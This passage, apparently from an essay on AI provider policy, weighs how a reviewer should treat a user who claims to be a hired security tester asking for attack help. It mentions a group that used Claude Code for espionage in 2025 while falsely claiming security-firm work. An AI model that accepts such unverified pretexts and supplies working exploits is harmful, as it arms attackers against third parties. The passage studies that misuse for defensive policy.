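A third possibility is that the user is a security tester whom a company has hired to break into its own systems, and the answers may add up to a working attack. This case is harder to settle because the reviewer can't tell from the transcript alone whether the company agreed to the test. The user's word isn't enough either, since the group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 also claimed to work for security firms. The reviewer needs outside evidence, such as a verified identity or membership of an access programme for defenders. Until the user provides it, the provider could refuse the exploit work without restricting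 the rest of the account.
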